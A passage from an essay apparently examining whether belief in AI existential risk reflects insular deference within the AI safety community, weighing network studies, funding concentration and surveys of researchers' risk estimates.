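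David Coady rejects Goldman's principle in *When experts disagree* (2006). As Alves and Posselt explain in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, Coady thinks followers can add evidence even if they can't assess the claim itself, because they may be good at choosing whom to follow. If many sensible people who know a weather forecaster's record rely on her, that is a reason to trust her forecast, even if they are bad at forecasting themselves.

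Jennifer Lackey makes a similar objection. She argues that a person who depends on someone else's opinion either does so critically or merely parrots it. Someone who monitors her source for signs of trouble provides some support of her own. Someone who merely parrots the opinion provides none, but that is because she forms beliefs irrationally, so we don't need a special principle about dependence to explain why her opinion is worthless.

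Barnett accepts much of this. If we didn't know whether Chad would trust Beth, his decision to copy her gives us new evidence, because it suggests that he found her reliable. But if we already knew that he had checked and found her reliable, his copied answer adds nothing. Barnett proposes that one person's opinion depends completely on another's when someone who knew how both people form their views could have predicted the first opinion with certainty from the second. This seems the best account of the three, since it explains why Coady's followers sometimes count and sometimes don't. When AI safety researchers admire the same few thinkers, their admiration is some evidence that those thinkers are reliable, but it is weaker evidence if the researchers also learned from one another whom to admire.

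Barnett answers Lackey's remark about parrots with an example in which nobody copies anyone else. Millions of people judge the sex of a chicken by its strut, and one person judges it by its head movements. Both methods are 90 percent reliable, and nobody misapplies them. If the millions say "male" and the one person says "female", an onlooker should be undecided. The millions are rational and may never have met, but their opinions count as one opinion because they all use the same method.

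For the network argument, how much people's opinions depend on a common source is a separate question from how closely the people are connected. People with no ties to each other can rely on the same argument, while close colleagues can check one another's work so thoroughly that each contributes a good deal. A critic therefore needs more than evidence of a tightly knit community to show that its members' opinions are redundant, and a defender who finds believers outside the community still has to show that they are independent of it.

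### The effective number of opinions

Most cases fall somewhere between copying and complete independence. *Dependent philosophical majorities and the skeptical argument from disagreement*, which discusses majorities among philosophers, complains that neither side in that debate had estimated how much damage dependence does. A standard formula from statistics gives a rough idea. Suppose that n people each estimate some quantity, that their errors are typically of the same size, and that the errors of any two people have a correlation of ρ. The average of their estimates is then as accurate as the average of this many independent ones:

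n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The effective number is n with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation. For 59 people, it is about 9 if ρ is 0.1 and about 2 if ρ is 0.5. Adding people soon stops helping because the effective number can't exceed 1/ρ, which is 10 if ρ is 0.1, even with ten thousand people.

To see what this does to a headcount, suppose that all 59 people believe in AI risk and that each independent opinion would have a modest Bayes factor of 1.5. If the outsider treats all 59 as independent, the combined factor is over 20 billion, which is absurd. Nine independent opinions have a combined factor of about 38 and would raise her credence from 0.10 to 0.81. Two would raise it only to 0.20. So mild dependence leaves a headcount with plenty of force while strong dependence removes most of it, and nobody knows the correlation in the AI safety community. (Using the effective number in this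 way is itself only an approximation.)

The correlation that matters is between people's *errors*. Good judges often agree because they are often right, and that agreement is no reason to discount them.

The formula also assumes that the people counted were not selected for agreeing. Philosophers widely agree that Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imaginary device that provides any pleasant experience its user wants, refutes the view that only pleasure matters. But Kahane mentions the philosopher Tim Mulgan's observation that many undergraduates find the example unconvincing, and Mulgan suspects that few of those students become philosophers. If people who doubt AI risk likewise seldom join the AI safety community, nearly all its members will believe in the risk whether or not it is real. Their agreement is then very weak evidence about AI, however independently each of them thinks.

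### Discounting people and discounting arguments

Everything so far concerns how much weight to give the *fact* that people believe in AI risk. The reasons they offer are separate evidence. If 59 people repeat one argument, an outsider should still count it, but only once, because its strength doesn't depend on how many people repeat it.

In *A Bayesian Agent-Based Framework for Argument Exchange Across Networks*, Assaad, Fuchs and colleagues (2023) measure the strength of an argument by how much more likely it would be to come up if its conclusion were true than if its conclusion were false. They observe that most agent-based models of opinion include only opinions, not reasons. Such a model can show how a community might come to agree on a bad argument, but someone still has to read the argument to find out whether it is bad.

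Yudkowsky argues in *Argument Screens Off Authority* that a person who fully understands an argument learns little more from hearing who accepts it. By that standard, defenders of belief in AI risk should be content to stop citing how many people accept the arguments for it, and critics who have discounted that number still have to answer the arguments.

In practice, people can't neatly separate the two. Most outsiders can't assess every technical step, so they rely partly on the judgement of people who can. The arguments they hear also come from a community that has spent years looking for support for its view and perhaps less time looking for objections. Many of the steps require judgement, for example about how likely a very capable system is to pursue goals its makers didn't intend. Kahane thinks debunking has most force where people have no further reasons to give and rely on intuition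 alone. Someone whose confidence rests on a sense of what is plausible that she picked up from friends who share it should take a debunking seriously, even if she can recite the arguments.

### Does the same discount apply to people who dismiss AI risk?

People who think that the danger is negligible also have colleagues, favourite authors and shared assumptions. Many of them have probably never examined the arguments and hold the view that is normal around them, which makes them reflectors in Goldman's sense. Kahane notes that both sides of a dispute may be open to debunking, and Ballantyne (2015) makes the same point in the title *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*. Critics who call the AI safety community insular are also less independent of one another than one would expect from their number, because so many of them rely on the study by Ahmed and her colleagues.

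Discounting only one side can greatly change the result. Suppose that the outsider, with her credence of 0.10, learns of two independent communities. One agrees that AI risk is serious, with a Bayes factor of 3 in favour. The other agrees that it is negligible, with a factor of 3 against. She stays at 0.10 if she counts both fully, because they cancel out, or if she discounts both completely. But if she completely discounts only the believers, she falls to about 0.04, although she has learned nothing new about AI.

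Critics might justify the unequal treatment by saying that the burden of proof is on those who predict catastrophe. That is a reasonable rule about who should argue first, but it doesn't make the dismissers' opinions any more independent. Assaad and colleagues point out that whether someone has met a burden of proof depends on the content of the argument, so critics who appeal to the burden still have to read the argument. Someone with no opinion about AI risk has nothing to defend, but someone who says the risk is negligible has made a claim that also needs an argument. Regulators expect a company to show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and people who fear advanced AI can say that its makers should have to do the same.

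Human extinction by machine is an extraordinary idea and perhaps deserves a low prior, but the outsider has already allowed for that. If she thinks 0.10 is far too high, she can start from 0.01, and an undiscounted consensus will then take her only to about 0.03. She shouldn't also discount the believers because their claim is improbable, since that counts the same consideration twice. She should also ask where her low prior came from, because if she picked it up from people who find the idea silly, it too partly reflects how many people hold a view.

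The only good reason for unequal treatment is independent evidence that one side is less reliable. Vavova asks us to suppose that W. V. Quine, who taught at Harvard and rejected the distinction Cohen accepted, had been "super charismatic", while A. J. Ayer at Oxford had been "a total bore". Cohen could then reasonably have thought that Harvard's students were more likely to have been swayed by a teacher's charisma, without assuming anything about the distinction itself. Goldman similarly allows unequal treatment when one side has biased interests. He cites a study of published research on cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the reports sponsored by non-profits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies.

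Critics of AI safety have evidence of this kind. The field depends on a few donors and often publishes on its own forums, and a critic can cite both as reasons to trust its consensus less without assuming anything about AI. On the other side, people who build or sell AI have an interest in believing that it is safe, though some of them also warn about its risks. Researchers who study other problems with AI may also compete with AI safety for money and attention. To justify trusting believers in AI risk less than skeptics, a critic would have to compare how much the members of each group depend on one another and what they stand to gain, but Ahmed and her colleagues studied only the believers.

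## How are people worried about AI risk connected to one another?

Ahmed and her colleagues described the AI safety community without counting the ties between its members. Other researchers have since counted some of these ties, mostly by looking at who writes papers together. Members of the community have also asked one another whose opinions they rely on, and the main funders publish many of their grants. Nobody seems to have mapped the ties among people who believe in AI risk, so this evidence concerns overlapping groups, such as people who write safety papers or use a web forum.

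### Dense, segregated and centralised networks

Critics call the community tight-knit, insular and devoted to a few leaders, often all at once. A network can have any one of these structural features without the others.

Density is the share of possible ties within a group that exist. Six people have fifteen possible ties, and a ring uses six of them, so its density is 40 percent. Segregation is a shortage of ties between groups. A ring of six people who never talk to anyone outside it is sparse but completely segregated. Centralisation means that the ties run through a few people. If five people are each tied only to the same sixth person, the group has five ties and is sparser than the ring, but all its news passes through that person.

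In a dense group, one batch of bad results can discourage everybody at once, as it did the six doctors who started with a credence of 0.55. Segregation can prevent that. Suppose there are two such groups of six, each fully connected, with no ties between them. Each group has about a 21 percent chance of abandoning the better treatment in the first round, but the chance that both do is under 5 percent. If all twelve doctors share their results, the chance that everybody abandons it is about 25 percent. But when the groups are segregated, one that has given up never hears about the other's successes.

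Centralisation did not predict failure in Zollman's simulations, where agents share results. It matters more when people pass on conclusions instead, because five people who adopt whatever a sixth concludes will also adopt her mistakes.

Step 1 of the network argument is about density. Critics might show that AI safety researchers seldom work with outsiders, which is segregation, or that they all follow Yudkowsky, which is centralisation. Neither finding would show that the network is dense. Segregation or centralisation could be a serious fault, but simulations of dense networks are not evidence that either one is.

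### Who writes conference papers with whom

In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Dani Roytburg and Beck Miller compared AI safety with AI ethics, the field that studies present harms such as biased algorithms. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and kept those that matched at least one of 114 safety keywords or 102 ethics keywords. They tested this method and found that it let in many irrelevant papers, so they had a language model check each title and abstract and discard papers mainly about something else, which left 6,442 papers.

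Roytburg and Miller classified a paper as pure safety if it matched only safety keywords, pure ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both. About 9.5 percent of the papers were mixed. They classified authors in the same way, using the keywords from all their papers. They then drew a network of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, with a tie between any two who had written a paper together.

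They measured homophily, here the share of ties that stay within one group, at 83.1 percent overall, 73.5 percent for safety and 68.2 percent for ethics. The overall figure is higher than both group figures because a tie between a safety author and an ethics author counts once in the overall total but appears in both groups' totals. For every 100 such ties, these percentages imply about 277 ties within safety and 214 within ethics. So 277 of safety's 377 ties and 214 of ethics' 314 stay within the group, compared with 491 of 591 ties overall, or 83 percent.

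If these authors had chosen collaborators without regard to field, only about half of the ties would have stayed within a group. Roytburg and Miller compared the real network with two null models, which are randomised versions of it. In one, they kept every tie but shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels among the authors. In the other, they kept each author's number of co-authors but changed who the co-authors were. Homophily was well above the level in both models, so the labels are related to who writes with whom, and the pattern doesn't come merely from some people having more co-authors than others.

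So the two fields are segregated, and the ethics side is nearly as inward-looking as the safety side. In a second network, which links papers that share an author, ethics was more inward-looking than safety, at 61.6 percent against 46.5 percent. Critics from AI ethics therefore can't treat having few outside collaborators as peculiar to AI safety.

The 83 percent figure may also overstate the divide. The three percentages are consistent only if every tie joins two safety authors, two ethics authors or one of each. But 2,328 of the 4,564 authors, just over half, were mixed, so Roytburg and Miller must have left them out of this calculation or assigned each to a side.

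They traced the shortest chains of co-authors from safety authors to ethics authors, and found that 88.1 percent ran through the best-connected 5 percent of authors. (The abstract refers to 5 percent of *papers*, but the results rank authors.) This is weak evidence that the link between the two fields is precarious, because the figure was still 86.4 percent with shuffled labels and 77.0 percent with rewired ties. Most of the concentration therefore comes from the shape of the whole co-authorship network, in which a few people have very many co-authors, and would appear wherever one drew the dividing line.

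They also write that removing the best-connected authors damages these links much faster in the real network than in the randomised ones. Their figures for the top 5 percent don't support this. After 100 authors were removed, the share was 81.8 percent in the real network, 77.5 percent with shuffled labels and 44.2 percent with rewired ties.

The distances between authors are a better guide to density. Only 4.1 percent of pairs of safety authors were within three steps of each other, and 23.6 percent were within five, whereas in Zollman's complete network everyone is one step from everyone else. Safety authors were still better connected to one another than ethics authors were, with 15.0 percent of pairs of ethics authors within five steps. Among pairs with one author from each field, 16.9 percent were within five steps, which is lower than the 21.5 percent expected by chance but slightly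 higher than the figure for two ethics authors.

None of this measures belief in AI risk. The safety keywords include "existential risk" and "power-seeking", but also "interpretability", "AI robustness" and "validation". Someone who works on making a chatbot less likely to produce insults can count as a safety author even if they dismiss talk of extinction.

Much of what the believers write is also missing from the conferences. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, point out that AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own and that researchers often discuss new work in preprints and blog posts. They compared the subjects of 1,780 safety papers and 1,770 ethics papers, and found that researchers in both fields worry about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance, even though the two groups rarely write together.

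### A map of 200 chosen papers

In a 2026 project, *What holds AI safety together?*, social science PhD students at Columbia University set out to map what people in the field regard as its canon. They picked 200 papers from 2015 to 2025 by hand. They began with landmark papers, followed up prominent researchers and forum discussions, and checked their choices against four expert reading lists. The papers had 1,815 authors at 363 institutions.

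Over 95 percent of the authors belonged to a single connected component, so a chain of co-authors links any two of them. This only weakly supports the students' suggestion that the community is densely connected, because 1,815 people in a line, each knowing only the next, would also form one component.

Papers with many authors also make the map harder to interpret, because it joins every author of a paper to every other. A paper with fifty authors creates 1,225 ties, many of them between people who may hardly have spoken. The students reduced this problem by giving each tie a weight of 1/√(n − 1), where n is the number of authors, so a tie from the fifty-author paper counts one seventh as much as one from a two-author paper. They couldn't remove the bias in how the papers were selected. Anyone who finds papers by following prominent researchers will tend to find papers that share authors.

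The map of institutions is more informative. Its assortativity was 0.087, on a scale where 1 means institutions work only with their own kind (universities with universities, for example) and 0 means they show no such preference. Universities were the most central. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind were the three institutions that produced the most papers, but their researchers mostly wrote with colleagues at the same company. Fewer than 10 percent of authors had more than one affiliation, but these authors made up over 60 percent of the top quarter for linking others together. Most of them had changed jobs in mid-career.

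*What holds AI safety together?* compares the field to a trading zone, where different institutions exchange knowledge, money, computing power and legitimacy but stay independent. This is compatible with the high homophily at conferences, because a field can have few ties to AI ethics and still have many among its own universities, companies and non-profits.

One reader thought the map's 200 papers were far too few, since a single training programme, MATS, had contributed to about 185 papers. He added that such programmes borrow mentors from elsewhere, which might make universities look more central than they are. The students agreed that fellows might list their graduate school instead of the programme where they did the work. Another reader objected that the map reflects what a few well-known people treat as canon. The students replied that every hand-picked sample reflects someone's opinions.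 They planned to compare theirs with a larger sample, but feared that choosing papers by keyword would introduce other distortions. They also had no other field to compare with yet, so it is unclear whether AI safety is unusually well connected.

### Whom people defer to

*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* points out that Ahmed and her co-authors noticed a heavy reliance on trust and reputation. People inside the community have complained about the same thing. One of them suspected, in an October 2022 forum post titled *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, that everybody was treating everybody else's timelines (estimates of when human-level AI will arrive) as independent when all of them came from about ten people. If so, members would be overconfident, and small groups of friends would converge on the same date for no good reason.

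The post advertised a survey, which 91 forum users answered. It asked whom they deferred to most, second-most and third-most on timelines. The two most common answers were "myself" and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the funder now called Coefficient Giving, each at least twice as common as any other answer. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers thought the views of Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky rested on such similar assumptions that one could group them together.

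This is the best direct evidence that influence in the community is centralised, but it has weaknesses. The respondents were volunteers, and some may have claimed to think for themselves because the community admires people who do. Views about timelines are also separate from views about danger, since someone can expect human-level AI by 2030 and think it will be harmless.

People may not know when they are deferring. One commenter on the post observed that when a trusted person gives technical reasons for a date, listeners may think they are weighing the reasons when they are only trusting the person. Another warned of information cascades, in which people follow earlier opinions instead of their own evidence, as the third agent does in the model by Noguchi and colleagues. A third described "anti-deference", the habit of dismissing outside experts such as Pinker because they disagree with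 the community.

One commenter traced a cascade in 2018, when more than a dozen people told him that AI was about to reach a certain milestone. They had heard it from smart people they trusted. When he asked a couple of those people, they said that other smart people were saying it and had heard it from Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. These opinions therefore came largely from one man. By the commenter's account, Hassabis was right, and AI reached the milestone about a year later.

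There is some evidence that people defer to others about the danger itself. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* discusses a 2022 post called "Death with Dignity", in which Yudkowsky said that everyone is virtually certain to die soon. The post contained few substantial arguments but made a great impression, which the critic calls "a testament to the power of deference". The critic disagreed with Yudkowsky and said so on the community's own forum.

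*Big Picture AI Safety*, a set of interviews with 17 experts in 2023 and early 2024, gives similar evidence. Eight of them called the field too insular, and four said that its members don't think enough for themselves and that some are too willing to adopt the views of a few leaders such as Yudkowsky, Christiano and Bostrom. But the interviewer also found more opposition to the standard views than expected. Seven accepted some version of the story in which a misaligned AI takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. The remaining eight did not necessarily disagree, since not every topic came up in every interview. All 17 took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, so the interviews can't show how people come to that view.

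*The problem of graceful deference*, a post from November 2025, gives the most detailed account of harm from deference. It argues that people who wanted to prevent an AI catastrophe followed Yudkowsky into technical research and neglected efforts to persuade the world not to build AGI. The post calls this a "distributed correlated failure". Wei Dai, a long-standing member of the community, replied that several of Yudkowsky's strategic mistakes had seemed obvious at the time and that he had argued against them in public. If both are right, deference did lead the community into a shared mistake, despite public criticism. But the mistake was about how to respond to a danger that these people already believed in.

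### Money, training and forums

Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a guide to the field's donors, puts Coefficient Giving's grants in 2025 at $409 million. This is far more than Transformer had counted for a longer period, perhaps partly because Coefficient adds many grants to its public lists late. It is also roughly 70 percent of what all the listed funders gave that year. On the funders' plans for 2026, the share falls to a little over half, as the OpenAI Foundation and others expand. (These shares are approximate, because some money passes through two funders and appears twice.)

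The number of funders overstates the number of independent donors. Coefficient's money comes mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz also supplied $29 million of the $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round, and Jaan Tallinn supplied the rest. Both men also back a newer fund, Lightcone Commons. A project with grants from all three may therefore seem to have impressed three independent funders when most of its money came from two or three people.

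Some of the people others defer to also influence grants. According to Manifund, Yudkowsky is one of fifteen evaluators for Lightcone Commons, and Cotra advises the AI safety programme of another funder, Schmidt Sciences. The research group FAR.AI lists Coefficient, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its main supporters in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). FAR.AI also belongs to a panel that gives the Survival and Flourishing Fund non-binding advice on disputed grants.

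In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, Yudkowsky argued that Coefficient, then called Open Philanthropy, had long operated on the view that human-level AI was probably more than thirty years away and that the chance of ruin was below 10 percent. He thought both estimates were badly wrong, and invited people who knew the organisation better to correct him. If his account is accurate, researchers who wanted to please the largest funder had a reason to sound less alarmed than he did, rather than a reason to exaggerate the danger.

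Two groups can share a funder without ever communicating, but training programmes create closer ties. *Apply to MATS Summer 2026* reports that MATS has placed 446 fellows with more than 100 mentors from the leading AI companies, government institutes and non-profits, usually for twelve weeks. About 80 percent of its alumni now work in AI safety or security. Fellows presumably learn from their mentors which dangers to take seriously as well as how to do research, but since they chose to apply to an AI safety programme, many must already have taken the subject seriously. Of 647 current and former fellows at nine programmes, including MATS, only 139 had taken part in more than one.

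Activity on forums is a poor guide to influence. Brooks analysed comments on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2024 and 2025 with PageRank, a method that gives authors a high score if they attract comments from people who attract many comments themselves. The top scorer was the employee whose job is to keep the forum's discussions going. Another high scorer writes a lot about animal welfare. Neither was among the leading names in the survey about timelines.

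### What a shared byline can show

Two people who write a paper together have almost certainly seen the same results, so a shared byline is closer to a tie in Zollman's model than a friendship or a common donor. Bylines are also public and dated, so a historian could use them to work out how quickly a disappointing result might have reached the people working on a problem. The Columbia students preferred co-authorship to citations partly because it is easier to interpret, since an author may cite a paper to praise or attack it.

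But a byline doesn't show what either author believes about AI risk, or whether one persuaded the other. They may have written together because they already agreed. Co-authorship data also leaves out everyone who influences people only through their writing. A reader convinced by *Superintelligence* has no tie to Bostrom in these maps, and someone who publishes only on forums does not appear in the conference data. The students say they are studying the structure of collaboration, not influence. The rumour that spread from Hassabis to a dozen people in 2018 would have left no trace in either map unless some of those who passed it on had also written papers together.

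## Is the concern confined to that community?

The surveys suggest that concern about AI risk extends well beyond the AI safety community but is stronger inside it. It is hard to tell how much stronger, because each survey asked a different question. It would be natural to explain the belief by the ties between community members if only they held it. If many outsiders hold it too, a critic has to explain their belief some other way or show that they got it from the insiders.

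### What insiders and other researchers answered

In February 2026, the organisers of a small summit for leaders in existential risk and AI safety asked attendees to estimate the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The 59 people who agreed to publish their answers gave a median of 25 percent. Their answers ranged from 5 to 95 percent, with the middle half between 14 and 50.

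Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, complained of an "echo chamber" effect. He said the organisers invite people partly because they share a cluster of ideas, tell them to read memos by some of the most central people in that cluster, poll them, and then report that the field's leaders agree. He guessed that the invitees represent about 30 percent of thinking on the subject. One of the organisers agreed that the event selected for certain views, but said Kulveit overestimated the influence of the memos. The organiser said that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered the poll before reading them.

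The dispute about the memos mostly concerns another part of the survey, in which attendees wanted more work on the danger of people using AI to seize power. Kulveit's point about invitations also affects the 25 percent, since someone who thinks the danger is negligible is unlikely to get or want an invitation. Panels of experts on AI risk have the same problem. Of the 272 experts in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 269 had worked on AI risk for at least two years.

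AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveys AI researchers in general. In autumn 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading venues, and 2,778 replied. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, nearly all of them answered one of three versions of a question about AI causing "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". The median probability given was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the third. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38 and 51 percent of respondents, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. Its surveys in 2016 and 2022 also produced medians of at least 5 percent. The group ran another survey in 2024 but had not released the results by October 2025.

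*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026), from a team at University College London, seems to show the opposite. In the summer of 2024, the team asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and sorted the 3,718 written answers by topic. Only 3.4 percent named existential risk.

| Who answered | What they estimated or named | Result |
|---|---|---|
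| 59 summit attendees, February 2026 | Probability of extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25 percent |
| 2,778 AI researchers, autumn 2023 | Probability that AI causes extinction or similar disempowerment (three versions) | Median 5 or 10 percent |
| 3,718 AI researchers, summer 2024 | The one thing about AI that worries them most | 3.4 percent named existential risk |

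The first two rows are less comparable than they look, because the summit's question covered every cause of disaster. One attendee said most of his probability came from events such as nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Some of the 25 percent therefore has little to do with AI escaping human control.

The third row ranks worries. A homeowner might put the chance of a serious fire at 5 percent and still worry most about the damp, which she has to deal with every winter. Likewise, half of all AI researchers could see at least a 5 percent chance of catastrophe while only 3 percent name it as their greatest worry. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* says the answers are valuable as evidence of current perceptions of risk rather than as predictions.

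Malicious use was the most common worry, at only 10.6 percent, so the same reasoning would show that nearly nine in ten researchers don't put it first either. O'Donovan's team counted "alignment and control" (4.0 percent) and "disempowerment" (1.0 percent) separately from existential risk. Together the three come to at most 8.4 percent, close to the 8.8 percent for misinformation, although some of the answers about control may concern ordinary failures.

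The answers to another of the team's questions are better evidence that most researchers are not alarmed. Only 9 percent thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

### The dispute over framing and response rates

Several AI researchers have objected to the questions AI Impacts asks in its survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI association, explains in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that he declined to take part after reading them. Some questions required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Tim van Erven did take part and regretted it, because the questions didn't specify how AI would cause extinction. Others pointed out that AI Impacts has received money from funders linked to effective altruism. Katja Grace, who leads the survey,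 replied that it matters whether AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should measure this.

The results give a reason not to take the exact numbers seriously. The median was 10 percent in the version that covered only catastrophes from human inability to control AI, but 5 percent in the version that covered catastrophes from AI advances of any kind. The first kind of catastrophe is included in the second, so it can't be more probable, and since AI Impacts assigned the versions at random, the two groups of respondents should have been much alike. In a separate study, people gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower when they saw examples of rare events, such as death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace says she knows of only one case of such an extreme effect, and that people should treat the survey's forecasts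 as rough estimates.

The two teams also disagree about whose sample is better. O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people and report a response rate of 7.6 percent, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed 4,260 responses, or 4.3 percent of those invited. AI Impacts had a response rate of 15 percent. It also paid respondents and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so that people worried about extinction would have no special reason to reply. Still, at least 85 percent of the people each team invited didn't take part, and nobody knows how their answers would have differed.

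AI Impacts has a good reply to the suspicion that worried people inflated its result. Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than humans also gave a median of 5 percent. This counts against the network argument, because people who have thought so little about a subject have probably not spent years absorbing a community's view of it. But it doesn't help the defenders much either, because a number made up on the spot by someone who has barely considered the question is weak evidence about AI.

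Both surveys are also old for this field. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle 2026) reported a newer one in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. They could favour that for many reasons, including worries about jobs and misinformation, so this result doesn't replace the 5 percent figure.

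### Why do the least familiar worry least?

Researchers who know little about AI safety tend to worry about it less. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people who had studied or worked in machine learning, most of them academics. Their opinions formed two clusters. People in one saw AI as a controllable tool that will have no goals of its own and that we can always turn off, while people in the other saw advanced AI as an uncontrollable agent that will develop a drive to preserve itself.

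About 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but 43 percent agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so the first figure alone is not clear evidence of broad belief in AI risk. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements. The two are consistent, since a person can think that engineers should take earthquakes seriously and that newspapers exaggerate them.

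Field also asked how well people knew certain terms. One was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same means, such as staying switched on. About 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Those who knew it better were less likely to think the risks overstated (a correlation of −0.23). Views differed more by familiarity with "scalable oversight" (methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors). Among people who knew that term well or fairly well, 15 percent thought we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41 percent of the rest.

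Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it. On this reading, people who study the arguments become more concerned because they learn something, just as an engineer who has read about metal fatigue rightly worries more about old bridges than a passer-by does.

A critic can attribute the same correlation to socialisation. On this reading, people learn terms like "instrumental convergence" on fellowships and forums where nearly everyone is worried, and they pick up the worry along with the vocabulary. People who know the technical terms of astrology are also more likely to believe in it, but this isn't usually taken as evidence for astrology. The correlation may also arise because people who were already worried looked for something to read on the subject, in which case neither the arguments nor the community changed their minds.

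Field's data can't separate these readings. A correlation of −0.23 means familiarity accounts for only about 5 percent of the variation in people's answers, and much of that may come from a handful of respondents. On a scale from 1 to 5, AI safety researchers rated the statement that the risks are overstated 1.57 on average, while academics rated it 3.27. Most of these safety researchers came from one fellowship programme in Cambridge, which also funded the study. Their reported averages are all multiples of one-seventh, so there were apparently only seven of them.

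Field also had people read a short text and then rate the statements again. Three of the texts warned about dangerous technology, and one was a news article that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions barely moved, whichever text people read. That counts against the idea that sceptics would change their minds if shown the arguments, although a five-minute extract is a poor substitute for the full arguments. The result is not evidence about socialisation, which takes longer.

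Worried people also seem to understand the technology, which supports the learning reading. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined forecasts by a group of mostly junior AI professionals. Three quarters of them saw more than a 10 percent chance that human-level AI would lead to "extremely bad" outcomes. The group's median forecasts of how AI would do in 2025 on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate, so the group had not greatly overestimated short-term progress. But someone can predict test scores well and still be wrong about whether people will keep control of the systems that achieve them.

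Socialisation can also explain a lack of concern. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), an essay by an academic AI researcher, describes a 2017 meeting at which the academics were averse to speculating about advanced AI. Their field had earned a bad reputation by overpromising before the "AI winters", periods of disappointment, and researchers had learned to emphasise rigorous results over predictions. This habit was sensible, but it would have kept them quiet about AI risk whether or not the risk was real. According to the essay, academics are still a bit more cautious than others, but AI can already do so much that discussing the subject no longer requires much speculation.

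### What months of argument changed

If people believe in AI risk because they seldom hear good objections, long contact with able sceptics should make them less worried. If sceptics doubt the risk only because they don't know the arguments for it, the same contact should make the sceptics more worried. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has brought the two sides together twice.

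In 2022 it held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The 169 participants included experts on particular dangers and "superforecasters", people with excellent records of predicting political and economic events. They exchanged evidence and arguments for four months and could earn money by persuading one another. Afterwards, the median expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at about 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at about 0.4 percent. *Expert Opinion*, a wiki page, reports these figures as 6 percent and 1 percent, which are the tournament's medians for extinction from any cause. The two groups still differed widely on both measures.

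The following year the institute ran an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to find the source of their disagreement. For eight weeks, 22 people, half concerned about AI and half sceptical, worked on the question. At the end, the concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was still about 20 percent, and the sceptics' was 0.12 percent. The participants looked for events before 2030 that would bring the two sides together, but even the best candidates would have closed only a small part of the gap. The groups were much closer on the distant future. The sceptics saw about a 30 percent chance of some very bad outcome from AI, broadly defined, over the next thousand years, and the concerned group saw about 40 percent.

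The sceptics remained sceptical after weeks or months with the arguments, so ignorance can't explain their view. Nor can isolation fully explain why the concerned participants remained concerned, since they had heard the objections from capable people. A critic could answer that eight weeks of polite argument has little influence compared with years among friends and colleagues who share a view, and that the concerned participants presumably still saw those friends each evening. That may be so, but the sceptics' friends could have influenced them in the same way.

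In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute introduced a panel of experts, which it surveys repeatedly. *Introducing LEAP* shows how easily people can misread such surveys. One result looked like a 23 percent probability of rapid AI progress by 2030. After critics objected, the institute changed its report to clarify that the experts had predicted what share of the *panel* would, in 2030, choose the "rapid" scenario as the closest match to actual AI progress. Experts answering that question are partly predicting their colleagues' opinions, so their answers are a poor guide to what they would think independently.

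### Concern from further away

Employees of AI companies are the most obvious group to check next. In July 2026, 1,171 of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which warns of "a real risk" that AI development accelerates beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories include the chief scientist of OpenAI. They work with the systems every day, which gives them evidence that people outside the companies lack. But the companies also recruit from the AI safety community, so we can't count all 1,171 as outside that community.

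The national security field is more separate from that community, with its own careers and habits of thinking about danger. *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, the Institute for Security and Technology's summary of a 2026 survey of people who work in that field, reports that 61 percent thought the probability of a catastrophe caused by AI had reached or passed the limit they would accept for the sake of American leadership in AI. This doesn't show how likely they thought a catastrophe was, since someone who would accept only one chance in a thousand could think the limit had been passed and still consider a catastrophe very unlikely. The survey also had support from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk.

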